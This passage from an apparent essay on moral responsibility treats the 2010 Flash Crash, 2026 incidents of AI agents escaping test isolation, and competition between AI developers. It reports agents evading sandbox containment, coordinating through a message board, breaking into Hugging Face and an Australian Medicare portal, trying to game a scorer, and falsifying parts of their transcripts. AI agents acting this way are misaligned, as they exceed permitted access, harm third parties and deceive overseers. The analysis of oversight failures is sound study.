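Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The pattern changed during the crash for market makers but not for high-frequency traders, whose programs therefore seem to have traded during the collapse much as they had on the quieter days before. The researchers draw no conclusions about causes from these comparisons, because holdings and prices affect each other. Their data also cover only completed trades, not cancelled orders.

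Kirilenko and colleagues described these firms differently in successive versions of their paper. In 2011 they wrote that the firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse by their response to the selling. In 2014 they wrote that the firms did not cause it "but contributed to it". The final abstract reports only that the firms' trading pattern did not change. That would be a weak defence against a charge of wrongdoing, since the Herald's officers also did on 6 March what they did on other days.

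A better defence is that E-mini traders, unlike dealers in some other markets, had no obligation to keep buying when prices fell. There was a gap in forward-looking responsibility before the crash, because the market depended on firms continuing to buy and no firm had to.

### Predictable parts, unpredictable whole

The fund's program sold at the rate its owner had set. The high-frequency programs bought and resold quickly and kept their holdings small, as intended. Anyone who studied one of these programs alone could have predicted roughly what it would do, unlike Matthias's elevator, which strands an executive because it is still learning.

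The danger came from how the programs acted on one another, and no firm could study that. The exchange published prices and quantities but not who was trading, and firms keep their programs secret. Even years later, researchers had no access to the programs and could not rerun the day's trading.

Waddell & Reed comes closest to being at fault. It could have set the program to stop selling if the price fell by, say, 3 per cent. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the sale as genuine hedging and noted that it made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, though the exchange had its own reputation to protect. A 2015 essay in Nautilus adds that firms like this may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. That is some evidence that the company could not have foreseen the crash, but it is not conclusive, because this sale produced the largest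 one-day change in any E-mini trader's position so far that year, on a day when traders were already nervous. A critic could fairly call the missing price limit careless. It is much harder to blame Waddell & Reed for a market-wide collapse that would not have happened without the other firms' programs, and the company had no reason to want a lower price for what it was selling.

### The trader in Hounslow

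The day after the regulators' staff published their report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". An analyst told the trade publication WatersTechnology that there had been no market manipulation (*Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

In April 2015 police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC alleged in a civil complaint that his activity had "directly contributed" to the crash. This came close to naming a single culprit, though one of the agency's commissioners had earlier seen none.

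The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes Sarao's method. One of his programs placed a block of typically five large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and he bought. On 6 May 2010 he switched this program on about 14 times. While it was running, its orders made up on average over 20 per cent of all visible sell orders.

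Sarao pleaded guilty to two of the 22 counts, one of wire fraud for a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014 and one of spoofing on 10 March 2014, almost four years after the crash. In the criminal case he admitted placing his orders on 6 May 2010, but not that they caused the crash. The sentencing calculation used his gain of about $12.9 million, not the losses of anyone who sold shares that afternoon.

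According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted the allegations in its civil complaint, which would include the one about the crash. But an admission in a settlement is poor evidence of what caused the crash. Sarao knew his own actions and motives, but he was no better placed than anyone else to know why thousands of other traders sold.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the allegation with a record of E-mini orders and trades accurate to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders had piled up at prices some way above the market, as one would expect from Sarao's method. But on the days they sampled, a surplus of such orders had little or no relationship to later price movements. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the nervous market and the fund's selling program were enough to explain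 it.

They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. In a market so close to a tipping point, any of millions of actions that day might have set off the crash. If that is right, Sarao is culpable for the fraud but not for the crash, because he does not meet the knowledge condition.

Sarao may still have contributed to the crash. The government's experts thought that surpluses like his did move prices. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now rule out that some programs were watching for such surpluses and that this helped to drive other traders away. Sarao had used the same program on 4 and 5 May without a crash, but this proves little, because the fund company could make the same argument about its earlier trades. Thompson's objection to the excuse from alternative cause applies here too, since clearing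 every contributor in turn would imply that nobody contributed to the crash.

Public accounts were less careful. A Reuters story in Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), described the charges he admitted as charges of contributing to the crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his help in catching other cheats. He had already spent four months in jail in London.

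Sarao was easy to blame because he had lied, broken the law and made money, while everyone else seemed to be going about ordinary business. His dishonesty is not evidence of how much he moved the market. Vasquez's failure in Tempe let the car hit someone, whereas Sarao's proven wrongdoing may have had almost nothing to do with the crash he became famous for.

### Halts that need no culprit

The safeguard that stopped trading on 6 May was already in place. When the exchange's computers detected that a chain of automatic sales was about to push the E-mini price more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent, from its last level, they stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. The check did not depend on who was selling, or on whether they were hedging, cheating or making a mistake.

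In June 2010 the SEC and the stock exchanges introduced a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In September they began a trial of clearer rules for cancelling trades, and in November the SEC banned stub quotes. A rule the SEC approved in 2012 prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. With a band of 5 per cent, a share's price could not fall from $40 to one cent in three minutes.

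These rules limit the harm whatever starts the fall, much as a five-minute limit on waiting would limit the harm from the mistakes of Matthias's elevator. They also give exchanges a forward-looking duty to halt trading, and an exchange can be blamed if it fails to do so. But they don't settle whether Waddell & Reed should have set a price limit, and they don't help the saver who sold at $17. In 2016 economists were still disputing who was to blame for the crash, so a regulator that waited for an answer before acting would have waited at least until then.

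The evidence that the five-second pause ended the crash is good but not decisive. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, though that correction may have required the pause. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

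Trading halts protect only the markets that have them. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar episode in US government bonds in October 2014 and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal".

### Which machine, and which person?

Suppose nobody was culpable for the crash itself, which is plausible but not certain in Waddell & Reed's case. The answer to the predictable-machine question then depends on what counts as the machine. If each firm's program is a machine, the answer is yes, because the programs were already predictable and there was still no one to blame. If all the programs together are one machine, that machine was unpredictable, and the answer is no, because if it had been predictable, the exchanges and regulators would have known that a crash was coming and would be to blame for not having limited price moves.

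The one-person question is harder. If one woman had written every program and switched them all on, she would have known both the 9 per cent rule and the habits of the fast traders, and she could have tested the programs together. If a test would have revealed the danger, she would be to blame for not running one, and the answer is no. If the market was as finely balanced as Aldrich and colleagues suggest, she could not have predicted from any test what would happen at 2:45 that day. But a test might still have shown that such crashes were possible, just as the pharmacy director could foresee errors without knowing which patients they would affect. A careful person who knew that would have added a halt.

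The test is harder to apply to this crash because it treats unpredictability as belonging to a machine and contributions as belonging to people, and here the number of contributions helped to produce the unpredictability. Imagining one person in charge also changes the events more than it does in the village, where one gardener could spread all fifty bags. A single owner of all the programs would have no reason to trade with herself, so there would be no market.

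It is more useful to treat each firm's program as a separate machine, because each has an owner who can change it. The answer to the predictable-machine question is then yes and the answer to the one-person question is no, so the crash is a many-hands gap whose source is scattered knowledge. Making every program more predictable to its owner would not have closed the gap, and neither would meaningful human control of each program, because a firm can meet both standards and still know nothing about the programs on the other side of its trades. The same worry applies to AI agents that interact with one another. The exchange was better placed to intervene than any firm, because it received every order and could stop them all at once without knowing why anyone had placed them.

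## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hundreds of agents acted on one another, much as firms' trading programs did in the stock market crash of 2010. In that crash, no firm could see what the other firms' programs would do, but OpenAI had started all of the agents and could have stopped them all.

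OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), appeared the same day. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free use of its models. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove confidential information before publication, and its handling of the incident was outside their remit. Readers can therefore check the two accounts against each other on what the agents did, but OpenAI is the main source on what its staff knew and when.

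### What OpenAI believed and what its staff had seen

OpenAI set up the test, ExploitGym, and ran it on its own computers. It consists of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software through a known kind of weakness. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied instead on isolation, which was meant to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another. But the agents needed a shared internal service to install software, and they used that service to get out.

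OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its own chronology makes "unexpected" hard to accept without qualification.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet, after two weeks of leaving notes for one another | An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
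| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff on call traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Awaited new tests | OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and began a new message board | OpenAI did not detect the escape |
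| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Staff followed an alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

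OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what it meant. Yet more junior staff had seen a message board in May, and others had connected one with the hacking test on 27 June. On the Herald, the captains' warnings reached managers, who dismissed them. At OpenAI, the warnings seem not to have reached the people who could have put them together. That partly excuses the leaders, but under Dennis Thompson's rule ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A company that tests hacking skills with the safeguards off has a strong reason to make one person responsible for collecting such warnings.

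It is harder to judge the employee who advised on 27 June that the test could continue, because that advice rested on one alert and may have looked reasonable. The decision to resume on 7 July is more difficult to defend, since responders had learned two days earlier that agents had taken over a service meant to contain them. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents then used one that nobody knew about. Nobody could fairly blame OpenAI for not knowing of that weakness, but it is open to criticism for still relying on a barrier the agents had just got through, when it might have assumed they would find another weakness.

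OpenAI could also have monitored the agents with a second model, which it offers in its products to review an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in records of the break-in. Blocking hacking attempts would have interfered with a test of hacking, but OpenAI could have used the reviewer to alert a person when an agent went outside its assigned target.

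### Why seven hundred agents joined in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not allow a break-in. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These are 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

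Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. They worked out how to produce the answers but assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI describes the agents' attack on another company as an attempt to find the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted information about how the scorer worked, and understand that OpenAI had not built the check the agents were trying to get round. If so, the agents attacked the company partly because of a mistaken assumption about how the test was scored.

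The agents also organised themselves. One began coordinating the others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the rest. Others joined the attack even after writing in their reasoning that it went beyond their assigned task.

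Some of this behaviour came from training. After the break-in, OpenAI searched the training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round an obstacle by tampering with their surroundings, and that this had become more common as training went on. Developers train a model by rewarding results, so a shortcut that produces the right result gets the same reward as honest work unless someone spots it. The records existed before the break-in, but they cover millions of attempts, and OpenAI says that hindsight helped it to search them. The agents' behaviour was therefore easier to explain than that of Matthias's elevator, although nobody could have understood it from a few examples.

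### A test that was online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that was its partner in the tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026).

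Anthropic told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access. Claude did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a "misunderstanding" between itself and its partner. While searching for targets, Claude found real companies and treated them as part of the exercise.

OpenAI's agents got past barriers that OpenAI had put up, but Claude faced none. Anthropic says the model did roughly what a hacking test requires, and that the mistake lay in what the two firms believed about each other's work. Anthropic has an interest in that account because it places the fault in the arrangements rather than the model's judgement. A more cautious model might have noticed that its targets looked real and stopped. But even if Anthropic could have predicted the model's every move, the model would still have gone wherever the network allowed, and the people predicting its moves would have assumed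 that the targets were simulated.

The partner may well have misconfigured the test, and the contract may make it pay, but the developer may still share the blame. The developer knows best what its model can do, and it could check the isolation by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test before starting. The partner could do the same. If each firm skips this easy check because it expects the other to do it, both are at fault. Uber and Volvo knew that their braking systems might conflict in the test car, and chose badly. Anthropic and Irregular apparently did not know that they disagreed, so the remedy is a rule that one named person confirms the isolation before every test.

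### The Medicare portal

OpenAI reviewed its own records and found earlier break-ins, including one in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to obtain non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

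OpenAI's security staff had written up the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency opened the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The portal had stayed open to the same attack for at least 34 days after OpenAI's staff wrote up the incident.

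Australian officials weren't especially quick either. They rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September. The agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he admitted that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its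 agents.

There is some reason to confirm the facts first, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time and may cause alarm. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen login details, when it knew far less than it later did, and Anthropic told the organisations its models had entered within three days of identifying the incidents. The difference may be that Hugging Face already knew it had an intruder, so OpenAI had less choice about whether to speak. Australia knew nothing and depended entirely on OpenAI to find out.

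There is no responsibility gap for this delay. Even if nobody could have predicted that the agent would attack a government website, the people who had read the internal write-up knew enough to send an email in August, and the company had the means to do so. Security staff, lawyers and managers may each have thought that another would tell Australia. If so, OpenAI had failed to assign that duty, much as the ferry company had failed to make anyone responsible for telling its captains that the doors were shut. That would shift some of the blame to whoever should have assigned the duty, but wouldn't remove it.

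A law can specify in advance who must report an incident. No US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents such as its agents' hijacking of a German wiki, according to Fortune (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Australia waited 29 days, almost twice the longer limit, although the European rule covers reports to a regulator, not to the victim. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome.

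When a company doesn't disclose a failure, it also helps other companies to honestly claim they didn't know about the same problem in their own systems. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI went public and found its incidents a day later, so the evidence was already in its records. If OpenAI had announced in May that its agents were reaching the internet, Anthropic and other developers might have checked their tests earlier.

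### Whether agents count as "many hands"

Thompson's problem of many hands concerns people who could each be blamed. In the Hugging Face case, those people include the engineers who designed the isolation, the staff who saw the warnings, the leaders who resumed the tests and the people who wrote impossible tasks. If an AI agent can't be blamed, as most writers hold, then the seven hundred cooperating agents don't make this a larger case of many hands. They also don't reduce anyone else's share of the blame, whereas each household in the village can say that forty-nine others spread weedkiller too.

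Using many agents does make their behaviour harder to foresee, because a group may do things that nobody would predict from studying one agent alone, as the trading programs did in 2010. It also makes events harder to reconstruct. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators assessed. These are good reasons to be unsure exactly what happened, but Helen Nissenbaum's warning implies that they are not good reasons to conclude that nobody was responsible.

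A different proposal is to treat a group of agents like a company, which the law can hold responsible although it has no body or feelings. Philip Pettit argues that letting organisations escape responsibility would invite abuse. The July agents had some of an organisation's features. They divided up the work, followed a coordinator and developed rules for who could veto a plan, and some put the group's aims ahead of their own scores. OpenAI uses the term "agent collective". If a shipping company can be a group agent, perhaps this collective could be one too.

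One objection is that a company lasts long enough to answer for last year's decision, keep a promise and change its procedures after a conviction. The collective had lasted about five days when activity on the board fell sharply, and what remains of it is mostly records on OpenAI's computers. Developers could build longer-lived groups, so this objection may weaken with time.

Punishment is a harder problem. A fine hurts a company because the company has money and its managers and shareholders want to avoid another fine. The agents owned nothing, so OpenAI would have had to pay any penalty imposed on them, and a court could fine OpenAI directly. Holding a company responsible also works partly because the people in it can be blamed too. People could blame the ferry's owners and also the managers who refused the lights. No member of a group of agents could share the blame, so all of it would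 fall on a group that cannot feel it or learn from it.

Pettit's own worry also counts against the proposal, because a developer could escape blame by blaming a collective of agents. The agents would protect the developer even better than the human operators whom Madeleine Clare Elish calls moral crumple zones, since nobody would feel sorry for the agents.

The proposal is more useful when agents with many different owners cooperate and no one controls the group. Treating the group as a single legal party, with a fund that every owner pays into, could at least compensate victims. This form of liability would not require blaming the agents. It was not needed in July, because one company ran the agents that took part. That company also had two months of evidence about how its agents behaved together.

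### When surprise stops being an excuse

Each incident adds to what people should have known. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, Anthropic described in April how a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, and then took further steps to reach the wider internet. A careful laboratory could learn from this that isolation might fail, although an escape on request is weaker evidence than an unprompted one. OpenAI had that stronger evidence from 26 May, when its staff saw agents on the internet without permission.

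People who know the field well were nevertheless surprised. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators called the Hugging Face attack "absolutely wild", and the head of Hugging Face told CBS that it felt unprecedented. Their surprise is good evidence that few people expected hundreds of agents to organise a campaign against an outside company, but much weaker evidence that nobody expected an escape. The risk that agents may get out and interfere with other people's systems is specific enough to justify a second barrier and a person on watch. OpenAI did not need to foresee the message board's coordinator to take those precautions.

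After July, it became harder for anyone to claim that such break-ins were unforeseeable. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry, but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of that risk. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, and those six runs made up three incidents. If nothing had changed and the incidents were independent, another 141,006 runs would produce three more incidents on average, with about a 5 per cent chance of none. Three events are too few to fix the rate, which might be five times lower or three times higher. Still, a company that ran such a batch again with the same arrangements could hardly say that a break-in had surprised it.

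The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August, after a group of states had written to the company demanding answers. In late September a safety group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the autonomous hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

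According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that only 27 of these incidents were public when he sued, and notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the count is accurate, though, nobody could treat the later losses of control as freak events. No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI may contest how many of the incidents happened before July and how serious they were. Both points would affect how much it should have known by then.

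In a public reply quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it can also count against OpenAI's conduct before July, since a careful laboratory guards against a danger that every laboratory has identified. The ferry's defendants could point to experienced captains who had seen no danger, but a laboratory that has identified the danger cannot use that argument. California law also bars OpenAI from pleading that the agents acted on their own.

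Bonta also cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. He alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, and that the run continued for two hours before staff intervened, although OpenAI had detected the escape within minutes. If that is right, the failure this time was that OpenAI knew about the escape but had not arranged for the run to stop automatically when one occurred.

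### Sorting the break-ins

The two questions apply only if nobody was to blame, which is doubtful in the Hugging Face case. Even if each person at OpenAI had a fair excuse because each had seen only part of the evidence, one person who had noticed the notes in May, traced the alert in June, found the takeover in July and then resumed the tests would clearly have been to blame. So the answer to the one-person question is no.

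Whether a responsibility gap would remain if the agents had been predictable depends on how one describes the harm. If the harm is another escape, a careful person with access to all of OpenAI's records could have foreseen it by 7 July. Staff who had never seen those records would still have had an excuse, so a many-hands gap would remain, caused by scattered knowledge. If the harm is an organised attack by seven hundred agents on one particular company, nobody could have foreseen it, and it looks like an autonomy gap. But the first description is the one that people at OpenAI could have acted on, and doing so could also have prevented the attack.

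The answers are the same for Anthropic's tests, and easier to reach. If one person had written Claude's instructions and set up the network, that person would have known that the two did not match. A more predictable model would not have helped either firm learn what the other had left open. Even here the responsibility gap is narrow, because one quick check would have exposed the mistake.

The best candidates for an autonomy gap are the first attempts in May, when agents whose tasks were blocked began looking for a way out without being prompted. OpenAI says these did little harm. By the time the agents did serious damage in July, people at OpenAI had seen them escape, but no one both knew about all the warnings and had the authority to keep the tests switched off. OpenAI now plans to centralise its response to incidents, which is close to having the overseer that Thompson recommends. The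 change will help only if that overseer can stop a test even when a delay could put OpenAI behind competing laboratories.

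## The race between AI developers as a source of structural risk

The companies whose agents broke into outside systems in 2026 were competing to build the most capable models, and many people who work for such companies say that this competition makes AI more dangerous. A developer that spends longer on safety loses customers, researchers and investors to faster rivals, and with them its influence over how others build AI. A less careful company then releases similar models anyway. Each developer therefore takes more risk than it would without rivals, and each can say that stopping alone would achieve nothing or make matters worse. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because it comes from the incentives that developers create for one another.

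### What developers say about their rivals

Anthropic made this argument official in February 2026, when it revised its policy for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", since the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore lists what the whole industry should do and says it cannot commit to all of it alone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's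 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The old promise was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. In their view, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, but now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

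An appendix gives two conditions for delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation the policy was rewritten to address.

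In July, 1,171 employees of AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for everyone to slow down together. The signatories include senior staff such as Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

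In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute, and he proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

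Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also approved, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

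Governments were less willing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw an attempt to curb China's AI development.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither promise in the appendix seems to have required Anthropic to accept such a delay in so close a race. A few hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible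 limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

### Does one developer make a difference?

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the excuse that one contributor makes no difference in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake is to judge an act only by its own effects. Parfit imagines two people shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He holds that an act may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

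Another mistake is to ignore small chances. If each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, engineers who ignore such chances will soon cause a catastrophe, because there are many reactors and each has many components.

An invented example combines the two. Suppose one developer's work adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. That is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths. The developer objects that if it stopped, its rivals would hire its staff, win its customers and add back nine-tenths of the risk it had been adding. Even if that is right, stopping would save 1,000 expected lives, more than five times the number who died on the Herald. How much the developer's choice matters depends on how its rivals would react.

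| If the developer stops, its rivals | Change in the chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| change nothing | 1 point lower | 10,000 fewer |
| replace nine-tenths of its effect | 0.1 points lower | 1,000 fewer |
| replace all of it | none | no change |
| replace it with less careful work that adds 1.2 points | 0.2 points higher | 2,000 more |
| slow down too, and cut their own risk by half a point | 1.5 points lower | 15,000 fewer |

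A developer's decision to stop makes no difference only if rivals replace its effect exactly, which would be a coincidence. In its policy, Anthropic makes the more serious claim that careless rivals would take its place and the world would be less safe. That may be true, but it is a forecast about particular companies and needs evidence.

Some evidence points the other way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon took more interest in it. He calls this influence a "Race to the Top" and thinks it is strong. If Anthropic can lead its rivals to be more careful, it can probably also lead them to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. Amodei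 admits that being ahead accelerates the field. A developer that thought a careless takeover and a general slowdown equally likely should expect stopping to save (15,000 − 2,000) ÷ 2 = 6,500 lives.

If a developer stopped building models and rivals replaced nine-tenths of the danger it had posed, they would presumably also replace much of the benefit. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A developer that discounts its share of the danger because others would build the models anyway also has to discount its share of the cures.

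In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective harm are accountable for it, whatever difference each of them makes. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and no single crew's bombs made much difference to the fire. This principle applies well within an AI company. An engineer who knows that the company is cutting corners and keeps working on the model is taking part in a common project, and she can't excuse herself by saying that a colleague would have written the same code. The principle applies poorly to the race between companies, because rivals have no common project and each would be pleased if the others gave up. Kutz treats harms without a shared project, such as pollution, as harder cases.

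Julia Nefsky thinks answers to this "inefficacy problem" like Parfit's and Kutz's leave something out. If the harm will be the same either way, telling someone that she belongs to the group causing it doesn't explain what she would achieve by leaving. In "How you can help, without making a difference" (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result that doesn't depend on that one act, as long as the result might fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. On this view, a developer that slows down is helping if the industry might fail to slow partly because too few developers are willing to, which is clearly possible with so few in the lead. Altman's promise to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators is a small example of one company's step leading to another's, though admitting them is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

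### A handful of hands

There are so few leading AI developers that each one's part in the race can be identified. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes "a handful" of companies in an outright race. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list only six signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that Trump published in September. One of the six, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. Alberto thinks two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate.

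Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race between AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. Two companies can be stuck in this position as firmly as fifty households, but with two it is much easier to see what each contributed, bring them together and check whether they kept a promise.

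Parfit's chapter also defines the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. A developer years behind the leaders would probably not be in that group, but a company close behind the leader might be, because it could take over if the leader stopped.

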